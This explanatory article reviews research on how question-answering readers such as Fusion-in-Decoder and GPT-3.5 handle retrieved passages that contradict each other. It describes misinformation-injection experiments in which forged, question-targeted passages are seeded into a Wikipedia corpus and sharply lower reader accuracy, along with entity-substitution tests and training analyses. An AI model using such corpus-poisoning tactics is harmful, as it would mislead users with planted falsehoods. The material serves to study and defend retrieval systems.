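# How question-answering models handle retrieved passages that contradict each other: Fusion-in-Decoder, GPT-3.5 and their successors

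## Retrieve-and-read systems and the two readers

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions from a large collection of documents without being told which document holds the answer. Most systems built for it since 2017 work in two stages. A *retriever* searches the collection and returns the passages most similar to the question. A *reader*, usually a language model, then receives the question and those passages and produces the answer. A chatbot that searches the web before it replies works in much the same way.

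Retrieved passages on the same subject can disagree. One may be out of date, deliberately falsified, or made up by a language model. The reader, which is the model that answers from the passages, then receives text supporting two different answers, and it often has an answer stored in its weights (the numbers adjusted in training) as well. Much of the early experimental work on this problem used two readers: Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which Facebook AI Research introduced in 2020, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

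### From the question to the passages

In an example with an invented bridge, the question is "Who designed the Orrin Viaduct?", the right answer is Thomas Hale, and the collection holds three passages on the bridge.

- The Hale passage: "Thomas Hale designed the Orrin Viaduct, which opened in 1874."
- The Lunn passage: "The railway company hired Peter Lunn, who designed the Orrin Viaduct in two months."
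- The arches passage: "The Orrin Viaduct carries a single track on eleven stone arches."

The Hale and Lunn passages are both *answer-bearing*, meaning that each contains a candidate answer, true or false. The Lunn passage is also an *altered passage*, because an experimenter replaced Hale's name in the original text with Lunn's. This technique is called *entity substitution*.

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern with a system whose retriever compared questions and articles by their weighted word counts, then passed five Wikipedia articles to a reader. Later experiments mostly use one of two retrievers, BM25 or DPR. BM25, the older of the two, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and corrects for the passage's length. It gives rare words more weight than common ones, so a match on "Orrin" raises the score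 far more than a match on "the".

Word matching fails where the wording differs. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, whose answer stands in a passage about "the villain Sauron". Their retriever, DPR, uses two copies of BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors. One copy encodes questions and the other encodes passages, each as a list of 768 numbers, and the score is the dot product of the two lists:

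sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

The system computes the passage vectors in advance, so that a new question costs one encoding and a fast search for the nearest vectors. In training, DPR sees each question with one relevant passage p⁺ and a number of irrelevant ones p⁻, and the training procedure minimises

L = −log [ exp sim(q, p⁺) / ( exp sim(q, p⁺) + Σ exp sim(q, p⁻) ) ]

which falls as the relevant passage pulls ahead of the others. The most useful irrelevant passages turned out to be those that BM25 ranks high but that lack the answer.

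Neither the BM25 score nor the DPR score measures whether a passage is true. The question does not contain the designer's name, so replacing Hale with Lunn does not change the word overlap that BM25 counts. The swap shifts the DPR vector somewhat, but DPR's training pairs come from Wikipedia and were not built to contrast true and false accounts of the same fact. A retriever that returns the Lunn passage is working as intended, since the passage is about the right bridge and addresses the question.

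Researchers judge retrievers by *answer recall*, the percentage of questions for which at least one retrieved passage contains the correct answer. This measure also ignores contradictions between passages. Retrieving the Hale passage counts as a success even if twenty altered passages are retrieved with it.

### Readers that mark and readers that write

An *extractive reader* can only answer with a span of the supplied text. Chen and colleagues' reader scores each word in a paragraph as a possible start and as a possible end of the answer. It then outputs the span with the best-scoring start and end across all paragraphs, up to a maximum length. Karpukhin and colleagues' reader also gives each passage a selection score and takes the best span from the highest-scoring passage.

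Given all three viaduct passages, such a reader will normally output "Thomas Hale" or "Peter Lunn", depending on which span or passage scores higher. It cannot output a name that is not in the text, or a statement that two passages differ.

A *generative reader* writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it can give an answer that appears in no passage. Such an answer can come from its *parametric knowledge*, the information stored in a model's weights that it can use without any passage. If a generative reader learned Hale's name during earlier training, it can write "Thomas Hale" even when the retriever has delivered only the Lunn passage. An extractive reader's weights may also tilt its scores towards one span or another, but they can never supply a name that is missing from the passages.

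### Fusion-in-Decoder

FiD is a generative reader. In *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) built it on T5, a pretrained language model with an encoder, which turns input text into vectors, and a decoder, which writes output text.

1. The retriever returns passages of 100 words each, normally a hundred of them.
2. The system joins the question to each passage and its title, with a short marker before each of the three parts. A hundred passages make a hundred separate inputs, which the system cuts off at 250 tokens.
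3. The T5 encoder processes each input on its own and produces one vector for every token in it.
4. The system lays all these vectors end to end in a single long sequence, H.
5. The decoder writes the answer token by token. At each step it attends over the whole of H, which means that it computes a weight for every position and draws on the vectors in proportion to those weights. It then outputs the most probable next token.

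Fusion-in-Decoder combines evidence from different passages only in step 5, hence its name. Encoding the passages separately reduces computation. Inside the encoder, every token attends to every other token of the same input, so a hundred inputs of 250 tokens involve about 6 million pairs, while a single input of 25,000 tokens would involve 625 million. The encoder's computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of passages instead of its square.

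In this design, the encoder processes the Hale passage and the Lunn passage separately, so its vectors for one cannot reflect the content of the other. Any comparison that could reveal a contradiction has to happen in the decoder, while it generates an answer that is often two words long.

Izacard and Grave trained FiD in two sizes, with 220 million and 770 million parameters (another word for weights), separately for each dataset. A training example consists of a question, its retrieved passages and the reference answer. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, write the quantity that this training minimises as

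L = −log p(y | H)

where y is the reference answer. The loss is small when the decoder gives that answer a high probability, and it contains nothing else. No label marks the passage that holds the answer, and none marks a passage as false or as contradicting its neighbours.

### GPT-3.5 as a prompted reader

GPT-3.5 here means text-davinci-003, a general-purpose model that OpenAI offered through a paid API. Experimenters who use it as a reader do not train it on the task, so its weights stay the same. They give it a prompt containing the retrieved passages, an instruction, the question and a few solved examples that show what kind of answer they want. The model continues the text with an answer.

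All the passages are therefore in one continuous text, and the model can attend to earlier passages when it processes later ones. This makes GPT-3.5 better placed than FiD to detect a contradiction, but it can take far fewer passages because prompt length is limited. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) describes experiments with a hundred passages for FiD and ten for GPT-3.5. Hong and colleagues used five, and gave FiD the same five to keep the comparison fair. They also ran GPT-3.5 with several different sets of solved examples and combined the outputs, since the choice of examples can change the answers.

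*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* tries GPT-3.5 as a prompted reader because answering from conflicting passages may be very different from what purpose-built readers learn in training, whereas GPT-3.5 has seen a much wider range of text and is more flexible. A general model also has extensive parametric knowledge, which could help it reject a false passage.

Researchers can no longer repeat these experiments on text-davinci-003 through OpenAI, which announced the model's retirement on 6 July 2023 and shut it down on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page. Microsoft let customers who already ran the model on its cloud keep using it until 14 June 2024, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* page. OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement, but that model was also scheduled to shut down, on 28 September 2026.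 Anyone can still run FiD because its makers released trained copies.

### Questions, corpus and score

Three sets of questions recur in the experiments. One is Natural Questions, which Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues assembled at Google from real queries to the company's search engine. Annotators looked for the answer to each query on a Wikipedia page. The open-domain version keeps only questions with answers of at most five tokens, and its test set has 3,610 questions.

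Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built TriviaQA from 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. They gathered the supporting documents independently, so a question's wording often differs from that of the text that answers it.

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* in the reverse order, starting with the passage rather than the question. They showed paid workers paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and had them write questions that could be answered by highlighting part of the paragraph. The resulting 107,785 questions tend to reuse the paragraph's words, which favours BM25, and some make little sense to a person who has not seen the paragraph.

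The retriever nearly always searches Wikipedia. Karpukhin and colleagues took the English edition of 20 December 2018, removed tables, lists and infoboxes, and split the rest into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. Chen and colleagues had earlier deliberately used only Wikipedia. The evidence might then appear only once, so a system would have to read precisely to find it. Large systems such as IBM's DeepQA also drew on news, books and databases, and relied on the right answer appearing in several places.

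That choice suited research on reading, but it left out the question of whether the text was true. Builders of these systems treated Wikipedia as reliable when training and testing a reader. In the experiments, "true" therefore means only that a passage supports the dataset's reference answer.

The usual score is *exact match* (EM), the percentage of questions on which the output equals an accepted answer after both are put in lower case and stripped of articles, punctuation and surplus spaces. If the accepted answer is "Thomas Hale", then "thomas hale." is counted as correct but "Thomas Hale, an engineer" is not, and the bare surname is correct only if the dataset lists it too. Even people fall well short of 100% on this strict measure. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against those of others, EM was 77.0%. Most of the mismatches arose because two people had marked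 slightly different stretches of the same phrase, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

EM is awkward for work on contradictions because it gives no credit for a refusal to answer or for an answer such as "Hale or Lunn; the sources disagree". It also treats all wrong answers alike, so experimenters who want to know whether a reader copied an altered passage have to separately count the outputs that match the substituted name.

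### Conflict with memory and conflict between passages

In this literature, "knowledge conflict" refers to two different situations. In a *conflict with memory*, the passages support an answer other than the one the model would give without them. In a *conflict between passages*, two or more retrieved passages support different answers to the same question. The viaduct passages can produce either, depending on what the retriever returns and what the reader's weights contain.

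| Passages retrieved | Answer stored in the weights | Kind of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Lunn, arches | Hale | With memory |
| Hale, arches | Lunn | With memory |
| Hale, Lunn, arches | None | Between passages |
| Hale, Lunn, arches | Hale | Between passages, one of which agrees with memory |

In each of the top two rows, the passage gives a different name from the one in the reader's memory, so the two cases look alike to the reader. It should answer from memory when only the Lunn passage is retrieved, but from the passage when only the Hale passage is retrieved. Correcting outdated or mistaken memory is a major reason for retrieving text. A rule of always trusting the passages, or always trusting memory, gets one of the two cases wrong.

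In the third row, the reader's memory is no help, so it can use only the passages. The fourth row is harder to interpret, because a reader that outputs "Thomas Hale" may have weighed the passages against each other or repeated an answer from memory. To tell these apart, an experimenter must first check what the model answers without any passages.

### Noticing, judging and answering

To handle contradictory passages well, a reader needs three abilities, and it can have one of them without the others.

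*Noticing* means recognizing that the Hale and Lunn passages cannot both be right, which requires comparing two sentences but no knowledge of viaducts. *Judging* means working out which passage is true, which requires something beyond those sentences: stored knowledge, agreement with further passages, a date, or the reputation of the source. Entity substitution makes judging especially hard because the altered passage keeps the tone and all the surrounding detail of the original. A reader may notice the conflict and still have no good grounds for choosing between the passages.

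The remaining ability is *giving a suitable answer*, and researchers disagree about what that is. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, hold that a model should not present any single answer when its evidence supports several. Hong and colleagues want the model to identify the reliable passages and answer correctly instead of staying silent. The suitable answer depends largely on where the contradiction comes from. If someone has planted a false name, the reader should give the true one if it can identify it. If Hale designed the first viaduct and Lunn its replacement, both passages are right and a good answer gives both names.

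A correct answer is weak evidence for any of this. Exact match marks a reader correct if it outputs "Thomas Hale" after seeing all three passages, although it may only have copied the name that scored highest. An extractive reader cannot report a contradiction. FiD could in principle, but it is trained only to produce the short reference answer. GPT-3.5 can report one if the prompt asks for it, and an experimenter can also have it list the passages it classifies as false before it answers.

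## Extractive readers on a Wikipedia seeded with false passages

One of the earliest large tests of contradictory passages used extractive readers. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CONTRAQA*, collected false versions of SQuAD paragraphs and handed them to readers together with the originals. In 2023 they revised the paper as *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*. The revision placed a retriever in front of the readers and mixed the false passages into a corpus of one million Wikipedia paragraphs. (The same group's later work with FiD and GPT-3.5 is *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*.)

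SQuAD suited the experiment because every question comes with the paragraph that answers it, so the experimenters knew which passage was true. They selected 10,026 paragraphs and paid crowdworkers to rewrite each one into a realistic version that contradicted the original in several places. A language model produced more versions by replacing phrases in the original. Some of the workers' edits were subtler than entity substitution. One worker changed a passage to say that Nikola Tesla had Sundays off, and another swapped "former" and "latter" in a comparison, which reversed its meaning.

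A fake passage of this kind contradicts the original somewhere, but not necessarily on the point that a given question asks about.

### Five passages from a million

In the 2023 experiment, the retriever returned five passages for each question, and one of five extractive readers marked the answer in them. DeBERTaV3, a Microsoft model in the same family as BERT, reached an exact match of 62.3 on the clean corpus. Its score fell to 58.2 when the corpus also held the crowdworkers' fake passages, and to 29.5 with fake passages aimed at the test questions.

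DeBERTaV3 scores 87.3 when given the right paragraph directly, about 25 points above its clean score with retrieval. It loses those points when the right paragraph is not among the five retrieved or when another passage contains a span with a higher score. The workers' fakes lower the clean score by 4.1 points, and the targeted ones lower it by 32.8, more than half. All 10,026 rewritten paragraphs together would make up only about 1% of the corpus.

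The gap between 58.2 and 29.5 comes mostly from whether the false passages target a particular question. SQuAD has about five questions for each of these paragraphs, so a worker who changes a date and a place may leave most of the answers intact. A forger who knows the question can change the fact that answers it. Pan and colleagues also measured how often relevant false passages appeared among the top five, and found 44.6 for the workers' fakes and 72.9 for the targeted ones.

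The assumption that an attacker knows the questions in advance is strong for a general search system, but more plausible for a contested subject, where anybody can guess what people will ask. The 29.5 best represents the result of a deliberate campaign on chosen questions, while the 58.2 is closer to the effect of scattered errors.

### A reader that has to pick something

An extractive reader trained on the original SQuAD has no means of rejecting the text in front of it. The arithmetic of span selection shows why. Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, describe a common way to make scores from separately processed passages comparable. The probability that the answer starts at word a of passage p is

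P(a, p) = exp(s_ap) / Σ_j Σ_i exp(s_ij)

where s_ap is the reader's score for that word, and the sums run over every word i of every passage j in the set. The probabilities add up to one across the retrieved words, which leaves nothing over for the possibility that all the passages are wrong.

Suppose that in the viaduct example "Thomas" scores 5.0 in the Hale passage, "Peter" scores 5.2 in the Lunn passage, and every other word scores far lower. The probabilities are then about 45% and 55%, and the reader outputs "Peter Lunn". A small difference in phrasing could produce that 0.2 gap. Another passage supporting Hale would not necessarily change the answer, because the procedure in *CONTRAQA* runs the reader on each passage separately and returns the single span with the highest normalised score, without adding up the support for each name.

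Training could give an extractive reader a way to abstain. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang observed in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) that every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in its paragraph, so a model need only select the span that seems most related to the question. They added 53,775 questions that the paragraph cannot answer, each with a plausible wrong answer in the text, and tested readers that also estimate the probability that no answer exists. The best reader scored 66.3 F1 (a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words) on the new test, compared with 85.8 for the same architecture on the old one.

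That kind of abstention does not help against the Lunn passage, though. The new questions test whether a paragraph supports an answer, and the Lunn passage fully supports one. A reader that could judge this perfectly would still answer "Peter Lunn", which would be correct by the standard of its training.

Pan and colleagues therefore used a separate component to reject false passages. In the 2021 version, they trained a classifier to tell real paragraphs from fake ones and averaged its trust score for a passage with the reader's confidence in the answer span. Exact match for RoBERTa-large, another reader descended from BERT, rose from 61.3 to 71.9 on sets of one true and four false passages. It had scored 87.3 when given only the true passage.

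The classifier needed 10,000 labelled examples for this 17% gain. With 500, the gain was 4%. It was also least accurate on the most careful forgeries, scoring 72.9% on the crowdworkers' fakes compared with 90.1% on the most heavily edited machine versions. This suggests that it had learned to recognise traces of editing, which helps against clumsy forgeries but is a different skill from knowing the facts.

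### Better retrieval finds better fakes

The revised paper compares BM25 with ColBERT, a neural retriever that stores a vector for each token in a passage and matches these against the tokens of the question. ColBERT was more accurate on the clean corpus, but adding the false passages lowered exact-match scores more for the readers that used it.

This happened because ColBERT also found more of the relevant false passages. A forgery closely resembles its original, so whatever helps a retriever find one helps it find the other. If BM25 misses the Hale passage because the question is phrased differently, it will probably miss the forged Lunn passage too. The system then gets the question wrong even on the clean corpus, so adding the forgery can't lower its accuracy on that question. A retriever that finds the Hale passage will probably also pass the forgery to the reader, which may then give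 the wrong answer to a question it would have got right on the clean corpus.

ColBERT loses more, but it starts from a higher score, so the larger loss does not make it the worse choice. The comparison does weaken the case that better retrieval alone would solve the problem.

Newer retrievers have the same problem. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) compared 12 retrieval models with the large language models each was built on. The test gave the beginning of a text and four continuations, one correct and three with a small factual error. The original language models usually scored 60–70%, while the retrievers typically scored 25–35%, where guessing would score 25%.

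Wu and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 reword the correct continuations to resemble the query as little as possible while keeping their meaning. On questions that two of the models had previously got right, accuracy dropped to around 30%, so most of their earlier successes had evidently depended on wording. The retrievers picked the continuation most similar to the query, while the language models picked the one to which they assigned the highest probability, so the comparison between them is not quite even. The retrievers' low scores are the relevant ones here because retrievers also choose passages by similarity to the query in actual use.

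Related evidence comes from passages that are merely irrelevant. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave a language model a question and one passage without the answer, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not answer the question. They defined the distracting effect of passage p on question q as

DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

so a passage scores near 1 if the model almost always tries to answer from it. Irrelevant passages near the top of the retriever's list had a higher distracting effect than those further down. Adding a reranker, a further model that re-sorts the retrieved passages, raised the average in the top positions. Amiraz and colleagues argue that an irrelevant passage which gets past a strong retrieval system has already fooled one model and is likely to fool the next. Their passages were off the point rather than false,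 so this supports the account of ColBERT only by analogy, but the selection effect is the same.

### People given the same passages

The 2021 version tested readers without a retriever by giving them a fixed set of passages. The table gives exact-match scores for four readers in that version. Each received the true passage alone, then with four unrelated passages, then with four fake passages (one written by a crowdworker and three by the model).

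| Reader | True passage alone | With four unrelated passages | With four fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 80.9 | 76.6 | 57.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.0 | 76.8 | 61.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.3 | 80.0 | 61.3 |
| SpanBERT | 84.5 | 75.3 | 59.3 |

Unrelated passages cost about 7 points on average and fakes about 25, so most of the damage comes from the contradictions and not from the extra text. (The paper puts the average relative loss from fakes at 41%, but it divides by the lower score. Measured against the clean score, the loss is about 29%.)

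Fake passages made by crowdworkers misled RoBERTa-large more than machine-made ones, even though the workers changed less of the text. A single crowdworker fake lowered the model's score to 72.0, while a single machine-made one left it between 77.5 and 83.0. The machine-made passages came from BART and GPT-2, both released in 2019, so this ranking may well not hold for current models.

The revised paper gave people a similar test, with each true passage next to three altered versions. People's exact match fell 17.5 points, from 86.6 to 69.1, while the DeBERTaV3 reader's fell 12.3 points, from 87.3 to 75.0.

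These figures make it hard to call the fault specific to machines. An older experiment found a weakness that affected models much more than people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, appended to SQuAD paragraphs a sentence that resembled the question but did not contradict the answer. If the question asked about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the added sentence might describe a different player in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". With one such sentence chosen at random, people's F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2, while the average for the sixteen published models tested fell from 75.4 to about 47.

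There, the paragraph still contained everything needed to answer correctly, and people who read it with ordinary care did so. A careful reader given a true passage and three well-made forgeries can notice that they conflict, but often can't tell which is true. Pan and colleagues note that even a human reader would have to know the event already or search the web, and most people do not know who won a particular match or signed a particular treaty. The main problem for both human and extractive readers was a lack of information. Outside such a test, people can withhold an answer and look elsewhere, which an extractive reader cannot do.

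DeBERTaV3's smaller drop in score is weak evidence that it judges truth better than people do. Exact match penalises people for marking a slightly different span of the right phrase, whereas a reader model learns the annotators' habits in training. Models of this kind are also pretrained on Wikipedia text, which might bias them towards a paragraph's original wording, and the side-by-side test cannot separate that bias from an ability to judge truth.

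DeBERTaV3 was right three times in four even though fake passages outnumbered the real one three to one. If every fake had changed the answer and the model had picked at random among the four passages, it would have scored about 22. It most likely did better because many fakes left the relevant fact alone. A forged passage that moves the opening of the Orrin Viaduct to 1881 and gives it nine arches may still name Thomas Hale as the designer. A reader that takes "Thomas Hale" from this passage is marked correct, even though its answer came from a forgery.

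As a rough calculation, if a proportion u of the fakes leave the answer unchanged, a reader that chooses blindly is right in (1 + 3u)/4 of cases. DeBERTaV3 kept 75.0 of its 87.3 points, or 86%, which a reader with no ability to tell true from false could match if u were about 0.81. If DeBERTaV3 had some such ability, u could be lower. The fall to 29.5 on the open corpus, where the fakes were aimed at the questions, suggests that it had none, though the retriever also affected that figure.

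Pan and colleagues caution that most of the questions are shallow and concern a single fact. Such questions are easy to attack by changing a few words in one sentence. A question that requires combining several passages might make a reader more likely to encounter a false statement, but it might also give the reader more surrounding facts that are inconsistent with that statement.

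## Why training on clean passages teaches a reader to copy them

Unlike an extractive reader, Fusion-in-Decoder can write an answer that doesn't appear in its passages, such as "Thomas Hale" when it is given only the Lunn passage. It still nearly always copies its answer from the passages, largely because of how it was trained.

### What the loss leaves out

FiD's loss is the negative log probability of the reference answer. It has no term for whether the passages are true, whether they agree, or how the reader arrived at its answer.

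A reader could be a copier or a checker. A copier outputs whatever name a passage gives for the designer. A checker compares that name with its memory and with the other passages, and outputs a better-supported name if it finds one. If both assign "Thomas Hale" a probability of 0.9 when given the Hale passage in training, both have a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105, so the training cannot favour the checker.

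If the Lunn passage replaces the Hale passage and "Thomas Hale" remains the reference answer, the copier gives the correct answer a probability of perhaps 0.02, for a loss of 3.91, while the checker's loss stays at 0.105. A loss as high as the copier's would change its weights quickly, but a training set of reliable text contains no such example.

If a share ε of the training examples did have altered passages, the copier's average loss would be

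0.105 + 3.81ε

and the checker's would still be 0.105. With 1% of passages altered, checking saves 0.038 per example. With none altered, it saves nothing.

Checking may even raise the loss, because a reader that sometimes rejects passages will reject some true ones. Suppose this lowers the checker's probability for the right answer to 0.8 on every example, a loss of 0.223. Copying then gives a lower loss as long as fewer than about 3% of the training passages are false, and further training on clean data would push the checker towards copying. These probabilities are invented, and other values would change the 3% threshold, but on clean data a checker that rejects some true passages never has a lower loss than an equally good copier.

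Few passages in real training sets are false, but many do not contain the answer. If the retriever returns only the arches passage, the reader has no designer's name to copy, and training can lower the loss only by storing the answer in the weights. Training therefore encourages copying when the passages contain the answer and memorising when they don't. The balance between the two depends on the retriever.

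### A reader trained on one passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, measured how often a reader answers from memory when its passage supports another answer. Their software found questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or location, then used entity substitution to replace that answer in the correct passage with another of the same type from the same dataset. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the reader still gives Germany as the answer.

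The substitutions worked in most passages, but not all. Human graders found 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and identified the intended answer in 82%, compared with 91% of the originals.

The reader was T5, the language model inside FiD. To separate the reader's behaviour from the retriever's, Longpre and colleagues trained it on a single passage per question, normally the one DPR ranked highest. At test time they bypassed the retriever and supplied the correct passage, then the altered version. They kept only questions that the reader had answered correctly from the original, and computed the *memorization ratio*:

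M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of altered passages on which the reader still gives the original answer and p_s is the share on which it gives the substituted one. A ratio of 0 means that whenever the reader chose between the two names, it took the one in the passage.

The reader trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time, and gave the original up to 20% of the time. A reader trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, gave the original up to 75% of the time. Longpre and colleagues concluded that common generative readers are unlikely to rely on retrieved information over their memory.

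That conclusion needs qualifying, because the reader mostly remembered answers it had practised in training. For the Natural Questions reader, the ratio was 29.5% on questions it had trained on, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, and 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. Its memory therefore gives little protection on questions whose answers were not in the training set.

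Larger readers repeated more. The ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, both on training questions and on questions with familiar answers.

The experiment on retrieval quality tests the loss argument most directly. Longpre and colleagues trained further readers on the passage that the retriever had ranked second, third or lower. The less often these passages contained the answer, the more often the trained reader ignored an altered passage at test time. Readers trained on the annotated correct passage, which always contains the answer, rarely ignored the altered one. This is the pattern to expect if missing answers force the reader to memorise and reliable passages let it copy. Every reader saw one passage per question, so the number of passages cannot explain the difference.

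An extractive reader trained on correct passages had a negligible ratio because the original name was no longer in the text. It still gave neither the original name nor the substitute on at least 15% of the questions it had answered correctly before the substitution.

The memorization ratio omits outputs that exact match scores as neither the original nor the substituted answer. When Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these from the generative reader, nearly half were answers found nowhere in the passage. One altered passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" (the original answer was "The Crazy Chicken"), and the reader answered "the oiled bird". Others were only variants of the original or substituted name that exact match had failed to recognise. A reader can therefore have a low ratio even if the substitution often leads it to give a third answer.

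### Training on altered passages

Longpre and colleagues saw answering from memory as the fault. To correct it, they added altered passages to the training set, about a quarter as many as the original examples, and changed the reference answers to match. In the viaduct example, the reader would train on the Lunn passage with "Peter Lunn" as the right answer.

The ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and on new questions with familiar answers from 27.1% to 1.9%. Exact match on unaltered passages also rose where memory had been least useful, from 32.9 to 40.0 on new questions with unfamiliar answers and from 21.4 to 25.8 on NewsQA. It fell from 70.9 to 64.9 on the training questions, where repeating a stored answer had helped.

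However, this training teaches the wrong behaviour to a reader that may be given false passages. A reader that has learned the correct answer, "Thomas Hale", and gives "Peter Lunn" a probability of only 0.02 now incurs the loss of 3.91, and training pushes it towards the false answer. This is worse than training on clean data, which gives a reader no reason to check a passage but doesn't penalise it for being right. The same altered passages could instead train a reader not to copy false claims if the reference answer were "Thomas Hale" or if labels marked the passages as false.

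*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) still uses this remedy, training a model on a set of counterfactual questions called ConFiQA so that it will trust retrieved evidence over memory. But the effect may be narrow, since Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that such data brought gains only on material similar to the added examples.

### Altering every passage

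A reader trained with one passage per question is a poor stand-in for FiD, which is normally trained with a hundred. Chen, Zhang and Choi therefore repeated the experiment using FiD with many passages and got a very different result.

They first counted how often FiD's answers were spans found in the retrieved passages, which was 96.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 93.8% on TriviaQA. Even when none of the hundred passages contained the correct answer, FiD copied a span in 82.9% of cases on Natural Questions and 69.6% on TriviaQA. A matching span does not prove that FiD took the answer from the text, since it may have memorized the same answer in training. But on about 71% of questions in each dataset, FiD answered differently from a T5 model trained to answer without passages, so memory can hardly explain most of the matches.

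Chen and colleagues then applied entity substitution to every retrieved passage that mentioned the correct answer. They did this after retrieval and only at test time, on questions the reader had previously answered correctly. The table gives their results for Natural Questions, in per cent. In the first four columns of figures, each reader was tested with the same number of passages as in training.

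| Passages in training | Answer recall | Gave original answer | Gave substituted answer | Memorization ratio | Ratio when tested on one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 2.7 | 53.1 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 86.8 | 1.1 | 50.4 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 88.7 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

As answer recall rose from 48.5% to 88.7%, the memorization ratio fell from 14.1% to 3.6%. The loss argument predicts such a fall. With the invented probabilities above, a pure copier's loss is 3.81 higher than that of a reader that has memorised every answer, but only on questions whose passages lack the answer. Averaged over all questions, the difference is 1.96 at 48.5% recall and 0.43 at 88.7%, so training puts much less pressure on the reader to memorise.

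Readers trained on several passages had low ratios even when tested on one (last column), so the fall must come from training rather than from having many passages at test time.

The effect could still come from either of two factors that changed together in training. Using more passages raised recall, the chance that at least one of them held the answer, and also gave the reader more text to compare and more copies of the same name. Chen and colleagues did not vary recall and the number of passages separately. The single-passage experiment by Longpre and colleagues suggests that recall matters on its own, but it does not rule out that the number of passages matters too.

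Other figures are also evidence that recall is not the only cause. The reader trained on one passage had much higher recall on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions (67.1% against 48.5%), yet its ratio was also more than twice as high, at 34.8%. With a hundred passages, the TriviaQA ratio fell to 8.5%. On Natural Questions, the ratio was lowest at 20 passages and rose slightly after 50. The hundred-passage reader was the original released FiD model, whereas Chen and colleagues trained the others themselves, which may account for some of the rise. Each row also covers somewhat different questions, because each reader had answered different ones correctly.

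The architecture may matter too. Chen and colleagues tested RAG, which produces an answer from each passage separately and then adds up the probabilities. When trained on five passages, RAG had a memorisation ratio of 15.3%, compared with 4.8% for FiD. They suggest that a reader that can combine passages memorises less, although RAG's recall was also about ten points lower.

With every passage altered, FiD's memorization ratio was 4.14% on Natural Questions items with familiar answers and 0.45% on those with unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues inferred that nearly all of this memorization came from training on the question set rather than from T5's earlier pretraining. They did not expect this result to hold for models with much more stored knowledge. It also covers only the case in which no passage supports the original answer, and memory has more influence when some passages do.

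The contrast with the earlier experiment is also smaller than it appears. Chen and colleagues compare their figures with a ratio of 27% from Longpre and colleagues, which matches the earlier result for familiar answers. For unfamiliar answers, the earlier ratio was only 1.5%, even with one passage. In both experiments, the reader sometimes repeated an answer it had learned in training and otherwise copied the name in the passages it was given.

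### One false statement in a hundred

None of these results tests the most important step in the loss argument, that training on a few false passages with true reference answers would teach a reader to resist false passages. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) controlled everything a model read and came close to testing this step in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*.

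They trained a small language model from scratch on invented biographies of 50,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university and a subject of study. Every document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. The model had to predict the first mention of a fact from memory, but it could predict the second either from memory or by copying from the earlier paragraph.

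Trained on this clean text, the model learned both to copy from the passage and to recall stored facts, and it learned to copy first. Kim and colleagues suggest that copying is easier because one general procedure works for every person, whereas recall requires storing separate facts about each. They then gave the trained model a paragraph with altered facts about a person from its training data. It consistently followed the paragraph, even when it was highly confident of the stored fact.

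In the next version, each fact in the first paragraph had a 1% chance of being wrong, while the later paragraph remained correct. Copying now occasionally produced a wrong prediction and a high loss. Early in training, the model still mostly followed the supplied text, but this small error rate was enough to make it switch to memory as its memory became accurate.

The drawback was that, by the end of training, the model could use a supplied paragraph about an unfamiliar person correctly only 31.5% of the time, since it had rarely needed to copy. When Kim and colleagues made some people appear far more often than others, as in real text, copying remained useful for the rare ones and the figure was 84.0%. That model also behaved most like an imaginary checker, in that the more confident it was of a stored fact, the more often it kept to that fact when the paragraph contradicted it. Without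 the 1% of errors, this relation almost vanished.

A short further round of training could again change how much a model relied on memory. Training on clean biographies reduced this reliance in a model that had first learned from noisy text, and a model that had first learned from clean text relied on memory more after training on noisy biographies. FiD's training is also a further round, in which a pretrained model receives thousands of questions with mostly reliable passages.

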